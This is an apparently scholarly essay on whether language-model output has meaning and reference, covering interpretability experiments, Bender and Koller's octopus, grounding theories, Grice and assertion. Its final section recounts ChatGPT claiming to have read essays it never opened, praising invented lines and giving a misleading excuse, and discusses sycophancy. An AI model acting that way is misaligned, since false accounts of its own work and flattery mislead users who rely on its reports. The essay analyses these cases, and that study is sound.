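Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested three left-to-right models, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The sentences came in pairs that shared a word, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". The models' states for the shared word differed most in the middle layers. In one model, the typical distance there was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means two vectors point the same way and 2 means they point in opposite directions. The distance was 0.22 for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where the word changes position but keeps its meaning, so a change of position can't explain the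 whole difference.

Scott and colleagues then copied the state for the shared word from one sentence into the other. When they did this in the middle layers for words with unrelated senses, between 66 and 79 per cent of the model's ten most likely continuations matched those of the source sentence. In the late layers, about 95 per cent matched. This higher figure is less impressive than it sounds, because copying the state so close to the output replaces nearly everything that determines the next prediction.

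These experiments refute the claim that a model represents "bat" in the same way whatever it stands for. They are weaker evidence that the differences correspond to the word's senses. Two uses of "bear" for the animal would also have different vectors if the sentences around them were different enough, and the comparison with "cat" doesn't show how different. In some test sentences, the decisive word also comes too late. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a left-to-right model processes "bank" before "river". The clusters in BERT and the two financial uses in Maya's story are better evidence about senses. Together, the studies make it likely that models usually distinguish the senses of a common word.

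The complaint that model tokens aren't words has a similar answer. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that a model normally receives whole into two pieces. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted much the same continuations as for the whole word, such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". They found the same process for assembling words in twelve models, mostly in the early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), however, reports that 23 per cent of multi-token words could never be recovered from the model's state at the word's last token. So dividing the text discards information about where the words are, but the network usually reconstructs it.

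### From an internal state to a word

A state that arises after a model outputs "bat" can't be the reason the word appeared. To have an implicit intention in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sense, the model needs an earlier state that leads to the word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for such states in the Qwen-3 models. They used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". The model has to output "an" rather than "a" because of a word it hasn't produced yet. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features that represent accountants were active before the model produced either word. Switching such features off made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them made "an" more likely where the model had got it wrong. In a Spanish version of the task, the features responded to the English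 equivalent of the planned word, which suggests that they represent more than a spelling.

This comes close to an internal representation that explains a piece of linguistic behaviour, but it works only a word or two ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen asked the models to complete rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom prepared the line for its final word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise reports that only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B, had a state at the line break that guided what came later.

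How far ahead a model plans affects whether its internal state is a good guide to what a word means. The last sentence about banks in Maya's story mentions "a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults" and then "a bank of earth". When GPT-2 reached the second "bank", its state still contained financial components, because "of earth" was yet to come. Suppose a model had generated this sentence, its state had favoured finance when it output the second "bank", and a random choice had then led to "of earth". If the state behind the word settled its sense, the phrase would be about a financial institution made of earth. The phrase is plainly about a riverbank, so the surrounding text is the better guide here. A person who wrote it would normally have had the riverbank in mind from the start.

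Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other reasons are less persuasive. It may make no difference to an untrained network whether its numbers encode English or proteins, but it does to a network trained on English, whose settings would be useless for proteins. And training that rewards prediction can produce states that do more than predict, just as natural selection, which rewards reproduction, has produced people who intend things other than reproduction.

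When they compare the model with Sita, they describe her in terms of thoughts and the model in terms of arithmetic. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, replies that an account of neurons firing wouldn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. So describing a model's arithmetic doesn't rule out intentions, though it gives us no reason to believe the model has any.

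Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have a good answer to the experiments. They say a set of vectors is open to many interpretations, just as a set of words is. A network may have one pattern for "bat" near "cave" and another for "bat" near "cricket", but this shows only that it distinguishes two uses of the word, not that either pattern is about animals or sports equipment.

### Three claims that can't all be true

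Stone and Stojnić sum up the dispute in three claims, any two of which rule out the third: chatbots' output is meaningful, it can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent, reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, as does Koch. Mandelkern and Linzen reject only a demanding version of the second claim and leave open whether models have the implicit intentions that might be required instead.

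The parties don't all mean the same thing by "intention". For Stone and Stojnić, it is an intention to change what an audience thinks, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. They doubt that chatbots have such intentions, because training makes a chatbot favour texts that score well, and those texts need not be the ones that convey one particular message. Intending something also normally commits a person to it and rules out other options, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's choices involve such a commitment. The features for "accountant" don't answer these doubts, but they do challenge the position of Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who set the requirements for intentions low enough for children to meet. Those low requirements make it harder to show that a model lacks intentions.

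Anyone who gives up the first claim has to explain why the output seems meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that ants have traced "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader, Sita, might automatically take the trail to be about an animal, even if she knows that ants made it. In effect she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, which gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning. They think people do the same with chatbots. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the output is "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", the reader takes "bat" to stand for an animal because the answer is relevant only on that reading. That reading is also more likely to teach the reader something, so the pretence can lead to knowledge.

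This explains how we choose a reading, but not why the reading is so often true. We can learn a good deal about bats by reading a chatbot's answers as English, but would learn nothing about them by reading ant trails that way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the output is useful because it reflects patterns in what people wrote, much as tree rings are useful without saying anything. But we had to discover what tree rings indicate, whereas we can learn from a chatbot's output just by giving its words their ordinary English meanings. The simplest explanation is that the output has inherited those meanings.

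Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies inherit meaning in this way, but try to show that models are different. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and everything else about the text had been the same. The model would have learned the same settings and produced the same output. They conclude that the model responds to the statistics of the text and not, as Lederman and Mahowald had claimed, to whether anyone could understand it.

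But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English*, and the copy would then have the page's English* meaning. If this doesn't make photocopies meaningless, it can't be what makes a model's output meaningless. It is also hard to believe that people who meant something completely different would have written the same sentences.

### Pronouns that disregard the speaker

Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim for people as well as for chatbots. They argue that the rules of a language determine what pronouns refer to, and that a speaker's intention can't override them. On their account, a conversation has a running record of the people and things mentioned so far, ranked by prominence. Each new phrase can change the ranking, and "she" refers to the most prominent female.

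The order depends partly on how one sentence connects with the next. Readers look for such connections even where there aren't any. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach" is puzzling because we try to work out how a taste for spinach could explain the journey. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", if the second half describes a result of the first, "him" refers to Phil. If it describes a parallel event, "him" refers to Stanley, whose name has the same grammatical position in the first half.

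Stone and Stojnić's best evidence is a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reports that people find it defective. They think the speaker mistakenly used "her" for Reagan, even though Thatcher is a woman, has just been mentioned, and would make good sense as the person Bush worships. Stone and Stojnić add that the impression persists even if the speaker explains that they meant Thatcher. The two halves are parallel, so the rule assigns "her" to Reagan whatever the speaker intended. Stressing "her" does allow it to stand for Thatcher, but in their view the stress also changes how the two halves connect.

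The example is good evidence that rules can block an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this much, since they deny that Sita can talk about part of a car by saying "boot" in Toronto. Cases where the rules allow two readings are harder. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence about Phil and Stanley as ambiguous between two underlying structures, each with its own rule for "him", but something must still determine which structure the speaker produced.

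For words, Stone and Stojnić appeal to the unconscious process that selects one word rather than another, and they could say the same about structures. This also explains the bat case. Sita selected the word for the animal, so what she said is false, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye think. Only slips of the tongue, where people select a word they didn't intend, distinguish the two explanations, and these slips favour Stone and Stojnić's.

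They also describe a doctor who wants a patient called Mary to get her medication at six. The doctor looks at a watch, points to Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped at four, an hour ago. A nurse who gives Jane the medication at seven can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. On another occasion the doctor texts the nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child, and the nurse tests the patient at four. Stone and Stojnić say it would be bizarre to tell this nurse that the message's meaning was an illusion.

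They are right that the text message says something, but it may not say what the nurse took it to say. We could equally describe it as a message about a school test that reached the wrong person. The instruction about Room 9 is a better example, because the doctor pointed at the room where Jane was. In both cases, though, the doctor meant to tell somebody something. So the cases show that words can say something other than what their author had in mind, but they don't settle whether words can say anything when nobody had anything in mind.

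A model might output "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" without any prompt. Under Stone and Stojnić's rules, the two main readings are that "she" is Sita, if the second sentence explains how Sita managed to see so far, and that "she" is Maya, if it describes what Sita saw. If nothing in the text or the model's state favoured either connection between the sentences, there would be no fact about which woman "she" refers to, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would be right about that output.

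But chatbots usually respond to something a user has written. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an exception for "tall" when the model is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". If a user writes that Malik is five and asks whether 130 centimetres is tall for his age, the question settles that the reply "Malik is quite tall" compares him with other five-year-olds.

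## Whether the model's internal states have to be about anything

A pattern in a network that responds to "bat" only when the word means the animal may still not be about animals. But when Luke texts that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, he expresses a belief about Peano. The ants have no beliefs about him. So it is natural to think that Luke's message is about Peano because something in Luke's head is, and that a model's output can be about Peano only if something in the model is.

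This explanation may be backwards. Luke can have a belief about Peano only because he picked up a name that other people were already using for the man. If his thought is about Peano because of the name, we can't use the thought to explain why the name refers to Peano. The names on a photocopy also refer, although nothing inside the copier is about anyone.

A photocopier only repeats what somebody wrote, but most of a model's sentences are new. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that we therefore can't explain what these sentences mean simply by appealing to a human author. They look for the explanation in the model's internal states.

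### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument that a system needs contact with the world is Bender and Koller's story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

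The octopus handles small talk well, because a reply only has to fit the messages before it. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" stand for, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. A may be satisfied with this, but Bender and Koller think that A alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, the response was "You're not going to get away with this!"

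The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that newer models often give plausible answers to questions about things like coconut catapults, and they retell the story with an octopus that A might never detect. If the claim about meaning is right, it must also hold for that octopus. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats the original story as a case where the octopus lacks some crucial information and a simple test reveals this. This reading doesn't imply that such models can never understand anything.

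Bender and Koller also say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. This is a gap in its knowledge, but it is poor evidence about reference. Putnam couldn't pick out an elm from a row of beeches, and Luke couldn't find Peano in a group photograph, yet Putnam could still refer to elms and Luke to Peano. Besides, A and B used "coconut" for coconuts in the messages the octopus studied, so its own "coconut" has a history of the kind Kripke described.

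Kripke also required the speaker to intend to use the name as their source did. The octopus wants to pass for B, so if it realises that B's signals are words, it presumably means to use them as B did. By Kripke's standard, its "coconut" could then refer to coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it probably doesn't realise that the signals have meanings, in which case it is more like a bird copying a ringtone. Either way, whether its "coconut" refers depends on how the octopus regards the signals, not on whether it has ever seen a coconut.

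Bender and Koller concluded that a system confined to language can't learn meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts this on some common definitions of "meaning" but not all. The conclusion follows if meaning is a relation between language and something outside language that such a system can't reach. Defenders of models can deny that meaning is such a relation, or argue that text gives a model a way to reach the world.

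### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text gives a model a connection to the world. They ask whether a model's internal states have "intrinsic" meaning, which is meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty with someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every string of characters leads only to more characters. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors.

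"Grounding" is the usual name for whatever would let someone learning a language from a dictionary connect its words to more than other words, but researchers use the term in at least five different senses.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | The word "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | The representation of a word and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and the sight of a pitch or the feel of a kick |
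| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they say | One speaker asks the other to rephrase an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | An expression and stored information | MYCIN, an early medical program, looks up a patient's symptoms in its rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the dictionary problem. Sensorimotor grounding, for example, connects the word "football" to a mental image, but something still has to make it an image of a football. They allow a partial exception for logical words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

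Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow from theories philosophers developed for brains to say what referential grounding requires. A state must first carry information about something. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, so a fire is more likely where there is smoke. Similarly, certain cells in an animal's visual cortex carry information about edges in the scene in front of it. The animal must also use this information. Otherwise the condition would be trivial, because every effect carries information about its cause. Even the ants' trail carries information about where the ants walked.

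But carrying information doesn't explain how a state can be wrong. Some drawings make people see a triangle that nobody drew, and the cells for edges become active where there is no edge. To call this an error, we have to say what the cells are supposed to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add that a state must have the function of carrying the information. On the theory they adopt, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it still exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it, and a heart that stops fails at that function. Similarly, a state represents edges if evolution or learning preserved it because it carried information about edges. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic, and the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) derives both conditions from them.

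### Which stage of training supplies the function

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model trained on text can easily meet the first condition. People who perceive things and act on them wrote the text, so it carries information about those things, and the model's states can carry some of it too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, so their thoughts about it depend on a similar chain. In a later blog post of the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that models differ substantially from people and animals because they depend entirely on such chains.

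The second condition is harder to meet. In the first stage of training, the error for each model token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.69 if *p* was 1/2 and about 4.6 if it was 1/100. This formula does not depend on whether the text is true. A model learning from Luke's article reduces its error by making "Peano" more probable as the name of the person who proved incompleteness.

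Their main argument therefore concerns the later training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and engineers then adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. Accuracy depends on how the world is, so this training preserves internal states because they carry information that helps produce true answers. When such a state contributes to a false answer, it fails at its function, and we can say it misrepresents something. Training for helpfulness may work similarly, because whether an answer helps someone also depends on the world.

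But the judges can only reward what they believe is accurate. If they had all read the same article as Luke, they would prefer the false answer about Peano. A critic could conclude that the training gives the states the function of tracking judges' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. Their view is reasonable when judges check answers against good sources, because the facts then explain the judges' preferences, but it is less reasonable when the judges are guessing.

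The argument may also fail to cover Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit it to subjects where the later training emphasised accuracy, and perhaps no judge has ever compared two answers about him. Training might still give the model's states a general function of producing accurate answers about historical figures, but it isn't obvious how this would give a particular state the function of carrying information about Peano.

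Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should make the difference between states that are about something and states that aren't, since models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, because even simple organisms have states that represent things. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, raises a different objection, that the later training controls a model's output without significantly changing its internal representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a state can acquire a function without changing, if it survives the new training because it helps with accuracy.

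That reply fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that history matters even when it leaves no trace. They imagine one model that goes through both stages of training and another that goes through only the first but ends up with exactly the same settings by coincidence. The two models would assign the same probabilities to every possible output. They still hold that any states that got their connection to the world from the second stage have it only in the first model.

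Suppose both models output "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". It would be strange to call the sentence false from one model and empty from the other, since both learned the name from the same writing. The verdict about their internal states may be correct, but it doesn't seem to affect whom the name refers to.

### What researchers can read out and what the model uses

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that the first stage of training can sometimes be enough. Predicting text is easier for a system that keeps track of what the text is about. Suppose a text reports each of 100 facts in 50 wordings. A system that memorised the text would have to store 5,000 sentences, while one that separated facts from wordings would need only 100 facts and 50 patterns. A network with limited storage therefore does better if it has states that correspond to the facts.

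One example is a model trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Nobody gave the model the rules or a picture of the board, but in 2023 Li and colleagues found that its internal states encoded the state of the board. This alone doesn't show that the model used the information. A doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray of their bones, even though the bones don't use that information.

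Nanda and colleagues therefore intervened in the model. They had found patterns of activity that corresponded to a square being empty, holding one of the current player's discs, or holding one of the opponent's. They changed the pattern for a square from the opponent's to the current player's. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, so the model had been using this information to predict legal moves.

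The experiments are good evidence that predicting text can produce more than a memory of text, but we can infer less from them about reference to a person. The moves in a transcript determine the position on the board, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a pattern in the transcript. A computer could generate legal games without a board, and training on them should produce the same states. Tracking a position also differs from referring to a particular man such as Peano, because many games can share the same position.

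Philosophers disagree about how much such experiments could settle. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to Pavlick the view that we should study a model's representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. To study names this way, researchers might look for a state that is active whenever a text concerns Peano, whether it calls him "Peano" or "the Turin mathematician". Finding one would show that the model distinguishes him from other people. They could then replace it with the corresponding state for Gödel. If the model went on to describe Gödel's life, that would show that the state affects its output. But the result would be the same if the state tracked writing about Peano and not the man himself. To choose between these descriptions, we would have to appeal to the history of the name or of the state.

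A similar study of truth would need even more care. A program might learn to tell true statements from false ones by examining a model's internal states while the model processes them. But most true statements in ordinary text are also widely accepted, so the program might be detecting popularity instead. To rule this out, researchers would need to test it on popular falsehoods and little-known truths. They would also have to alter the states and see whether the output changed, because a model's states might distinguish true statements from false ones while the model still outputs whatever the user would like to hear.

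### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption behind the octopus story, that reference is the key to meaning. They say Bender and Koller never showed this. "Justice" is a meaningful word, although we can't point to its referent, and we can think about an accordion the size of an aphid, although none exists.

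Piantadosi and Hill argue that reference isn't what gives many ordinary words their meaning either. A country could issue postage stamps that are made of glass, too small to see, or only available online. We would still recognise them as stamps because people buy them to have letters delivered. The concept of a stamp depends on its connections with payment, letters and delivery, which they call its conceptual role. On their view, people who didn't know the chemical composition of water still had a meaningful concept of it, and the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut even if it doesn't know what one looks like.

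Text can teach a model about conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite experiments showing that models trained only on text represent many of the similarities between colours. In one study, Patel and Pavlick gave models a few colour words paired with numerical colour values and tested whether the models could find the values for other words. Piantadosi and Hill take the results to suggest that the models already had the right relations between the colours and needed only a few examples to connect them to the numbers.

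If conceptual role determines meaning, the models with identical settings but different training have exactly the same meanings. Piantadosi and Hill say we can't work out what a system means from its training data or the goal of its training, only from the relations between its internal states. This is almost the opposite of Coelho Mollo and Millière's view.

The account separates Luke and the model from the ants, since nothing in the ants relates "Peano" to arithmetic or Italy. It explains less well why Luke's message is false. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relationships between concepts allows someone to determine a word's reference, but Luke's concept of Peano is related mainly to a proof by Gödel. So the account, like descriptivism, would wrongly make Gödel the referent of Luke's "Peano".

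They have a partial answer, because they treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. It is surely relevant to names of people. But then something has to connect a name to its bearer, and we can't learn what from the examples of justice and postage stamps.

### Whether words connect to the world at all

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply to Mandelkern and Linzen and object to the whole idea of a connection between words and things. They grant that the appeal to history works, on its own terms, for names and for words like "water". It is harder to say what the history of "democracy" leads back to, and Baggio and Murphy think it leads to concepts. Words such as "here" and "us" are also difficult because they depend on a speaker's location or intentions, and a model has neither.

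In their own account, words are instructions that a mind uses to assemble concepts, and sentences connect with our internal models of the world. They describe a scene in which John and James are hunting each other. We could say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John unathletically but skilfully. They argue that no event could be both skilful and unskilful, so these descriptions must reflect how people think rather than what the event is like. But an externalist can reply that there were two chases.

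Baggio and Murphy agree that Luke said something false, by which they mean false according to our internal models of the world. They add that Luke's text and the ants' trail give our language faculty exactly the same data, and that the difference between them lies in our own internal states, since a virus on the phone might have produced the message. They are right that a reader can't see the difference on the screen. But a reader who took a virus's message for Luke's would be mistaken, despite being in the same internal state as if Luke had sent it, so the difference must lie partly outside the reader.

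Their account of falsehood has a similar problem. In Luke's internal model, Peano did prove incompleteness. If everyone had read the same careless article, the sentence would be true in everyone's internal model, but Peano still wouldn't have proved the theorem. Baggio and Murphy want a standard that doesn't vary with the reader. They complain that if "Peano taught in Bologna" means nothing when a machine produces it, it can be false only because of how users interpret it, and there is no way to decide between competing interpretations. Yet they then say that machine output can be true or false only relative to the judgements of our own language capacity.

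They also ask whether a model that learned only from photographs of ant trails would have any philosophical interest. The trails all happen to spell out English sentences, and the model is as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia. They consider the answer obvious and intend the case as a criticism of Mandelkern and Linzen. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that this model's "Peano" refers to nobody, because nobody used the marks it learned from to refer to anyone. The case is more awkward for Piantadosi and Hill, since the relations between the model's internal states could be the same as in an ordinary model.

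### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts the externalist account of how names get passed on, but objects to the image of a word "hooking onto" a thing. We can't inspect the link between a word and an object in another person's mind. We judge that people are talking about Paris because they use the name appropriately, distinguish the city from others, answer questions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls this a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social practices through which an expression comes to be about a particular thing.

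Models lack people's memories, perceptions and feelings. According to Rhee, they acquire a more limited profile of a named thing because people's ways of using a name leave traces in writing, and training turns those traces into stable numerical patterns spread across the network. This is how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and connect the Golden Gate Bridge with a city, an appearance and a history. Rhee cites research that found patterns for particular entities inside models, but regards it as indirect evidence for a derivative form of reference, not as proof that models refer as people do.

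The histories of the two accountants called John Smith both contribute to every "John Smith" that a model outputs. A separate profile for each man would explain which history a particular output continues.

But a profile alone can't determine what a name refers to, because Luke's profile of Peano fits Gödel better than Peano. Rhee's account allows for this, since it keeps the historical connection and uses the profile to explain how someone can use the name. It also counts accepting corrections as part of the profile, and Luke accepts them.

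### Images, searches and tools

The octopus and the dictionary were meant to show what a system can't learn from text alone. Leading models now also take in images, and developers connect them to search engines and other tools. An octopus with a camera could certainly learn to pick out a coconut. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* reads Bender and Koller as allowing that such additions could change the octopus's situation, especially if it could cooperate with people on topics and scenes they share.

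Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, is rewarded only for correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures and captions. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model divides a spoken instruction into steps for the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the model's states gain no new connection to the world. RT-2's training, by contrast, links images and instructions to movements that achieve something, and it preserves states because they help the robot act successfully.

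For some words, however, a camera makes an immediate difference. Suppose a user points a phone at a mug and the chatbot outputs "That mug is cracked". Nothing in the training text could have made "that mug" refer to this mug, so the reference has to come from the image. Similarly, a clock could supply a time for "now" and a location signal a place for "here". This meets part of Baggio and Murphy's objection. It is less clear what represents the mug. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, to the temporary state of the whole system or to a loop of tool use that extends over time.

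None of this matters much for "Peano", because people today learned Peano's name from other people or from writing. A photograph would let a model match his name to his face, as it would for Luke, but only because someone who already knew his name wrote the caption. A chatbot that searches for Peano before it replies can take the name from the page it finds, which connects the name to the same man in a second way. The search may also turn up the fact that Gödel proved the theorem. Searching makes the false sentence less likely, but if the chatbot outputs it anyway, the sentence is still about Peano.

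Grindrod argues that we should stop testing models against theories of mental content and use theories of linguistic content instead. On this view, even if a model's internal states aren't about anything, its output can be meaningful because it uses words from a language that already exists. One such theory is Evans's later account of naming, which distinguishes producers, who know the bearer of a name and keep its use tied to that person, from consumers, who depend on the producers. Grindrod thinks a model can be a consumer of a name but not a producer. When a name belongs to a living person, that person's friends can be producers and the model can't. But hardly anyone alive can have known Peano, so Luke and his logic teacher are consumers of his name too.

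## Who, if anyone, says something false

If someone photocopies Luke's message, the copy contains a false sentence about Peano, but it was Luke who told people something false, not the photocopier. His classmates can ask him where he got the idea, and he will probably be embarrassed when he finds out about Gödel. So even if we accept that a chatbot's "Peano" refers to Peano and that its sentence about him is false, we can still doubt that anyone has said anything false. To settle that doubt, we need to know what Luke did that the photocopier didn't.

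### What Grice required of a speaker

H. P. Grice's "Meaning" (1957) distinguishes two senses of the verb "mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. What something means can be false only if the meaning is non-natural. The ants' trail has the natural meaning that ants have walked there, but it can't have the natural meaning that Peano proved the theorem, because he didn't.

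For a speaker to mean something non-naturally, Grice required three intentions. The speaker must intend:

1. to produce some response in an audience, such as a belief;
2. the audience to recognise that intention;
3. this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding.

Grice used examples to show why the later clauses are needed. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to believe that B is the murderer, but the trick works only if the detective doesn't notice that anyone wants this. Planting the handkerchief isn't a way of telling the detective anything. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he doesn't hide his intention. But the head would convince her that John was dead whatever Herod intended, so Grice denied that Herod meant by it that John was dead.

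Luke meets all three conditions if he wants a friend to believe that Peano proved the theorem, wants the friend to see that he wants this, and expects the friend to believe it partly because he is telling them. The ants have no audience in mind. A parrot that squawks the same sentence may want a response, such as a peanut, but it isn't trying to change what its owner believes about Peano.

The chatbot is harder to classify. Stone and Stojnić point out that training on ratings fits a chatbot's output to the average preferences of paid raters, not to the beliefs of the person reading it. Such training can even reward particular words regardless of what they convey. In their example, a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds "I think it's P", and a chatbot whose training favoured agreement might output "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. Even if a chatbot did aim to produce a belief, the second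 and third clauses require it to aim to do so through the user's recognition of that aim. Stone and Stojnić ask what such an aim could be in a system that selects text by its score. Users also do not need to recognise any such aim to trust a chatbot. They can trust it as they trust a thermometer, because it is usually right.

But people can fail Grice's test too. Suppose Luke writes his sentence in an exam. He doesn't expect to convince the examiner, who presumably knows who proved the theorem, but he has still given a false answer. Grice later revised the analysis to let the intended response be a belief about what the speaker believes. This covers the exam, because Luke wants the examiner to think that he believes his answer. It doesn't obviously cover Luke muttering the sentence to himself while he studies. If muttering it counts as saying something false, the fact that a chatbot fails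 Grice's test doesn't prove that it says nothing.

### Answering for a claim

A different account defines assertion by what the speaker becomes responsible for. In the philosopher Robert Brandom's version, a person who asserts something takes on a duty to defend it if challenged. The assertion also entitles others to repeat the claim and refer challenges back to that person. When a classmate replies "No, that was Gödel", Luke has to give a reason or back down. If his friend has already repeated the claim, the friend can say it came from Luke.

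Green uses the same idea to distinguish two of Austin's kinds of speech act. A person who utters a sentence and understands it performs a locutionary act. An illocutionary act, such as a claim or a report, also commits the speaker to the content. An actor who says on stage that the dog barks performs only the locutionary act, so nobody can accuse the actor of lying if there is no dog.

On this account, too, the ants and the parrot assert nothing. Nobody could sensibly ask the parrot for its evidence. A chatbot does respond to such a request, often with reasons or a correction, but it may repeat the false sentence to someone else an hour later. If Luke withdrew his claim and then repeated it to the next person he met, his classmates would think he hadn't really withdrawn it.

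### The essays that ChatGPT had not opened

Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of her exchange with ChatGPT in June 2025. The lines about Madonna and Instagram, which she had never written, came late in the exchange. Early on, she asked how ChatGPT would know which of her essays were strongest, and the reply was that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She then sent a link to an essay and got back praise for it as "a stunning piece". According to Stone and Stojnić, the system had not retrieved the text.

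When Guinzburg later asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her work, it produced the reply that it was reading "every word", followed by praise for the invented lines. After she objected, it produced the explanation that it could usually read pages on Medium but had failed to open an essay on another site, Substack. This was also misleading, because it hadn't read the Medium essays either.

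Stone and Stojnić extend their point about charges of hallucination to charges of flattery. To say that ChatGPT flattered Guinzburg, we have to take the output as praise. Researchers use "sycophancy" for chatbots' tendency to fit their output to what users believe or want to hear, and they can't measure this tendency without knowing what the output means. Critics of chatbots therefore have as much reason as enthusiasts to accept that the output has truth conditions.

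The claim to have read every word raises a difficulty that the invented quotations don't, because it begins with "I", which normally refers to whoever is speaking. If ChatGPT isn't a speaker, "I" may refer to nothing, and the sentence may not be false. But "I" can refer to something that isn't speaking. When the label on a shampoo bottle reads "I am made from recycled plastic", "I" clearly stands for the bottle, and the label is false if the plastic is new. In the same way, "I" in the output can stand for ChatGPT whether or not ChatGPT asserts anything.

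A sceptic can describe the episode without granting that the output had any meaning. On this description, ChatGPT produced text that readers take to say it had read the essays, and strings they take to be quotations, but it neither falsely claimed to have read the essays nor invented quotations. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome. They also warn that somebody who followed it consistently might conclude that human speech, too, means only what its audience takes it to mean.

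Long-windedness is a minor drawback if the view is true. A more serious problem is that readers can misread a chatbot's output, as they can misread Luke's message. If a hurried reader misses the "didn't" in "Peano didn't prove that arithmetic is incomplete", a developer who counted the error against the chatbot would be measuring the wrong thing. The sceptic can reply that only careful readers who know English should count. But what such readers take the sentence to mean is what it means in English, so the rewording relies on the standard it was supposed to replace. Careful readers would also take the ants' trail to mean that Peano proved the theorem. A sceptic who wants to criticise chatbots but not ants must therefore point to a further difference, and the most obvious one is the history of the words.

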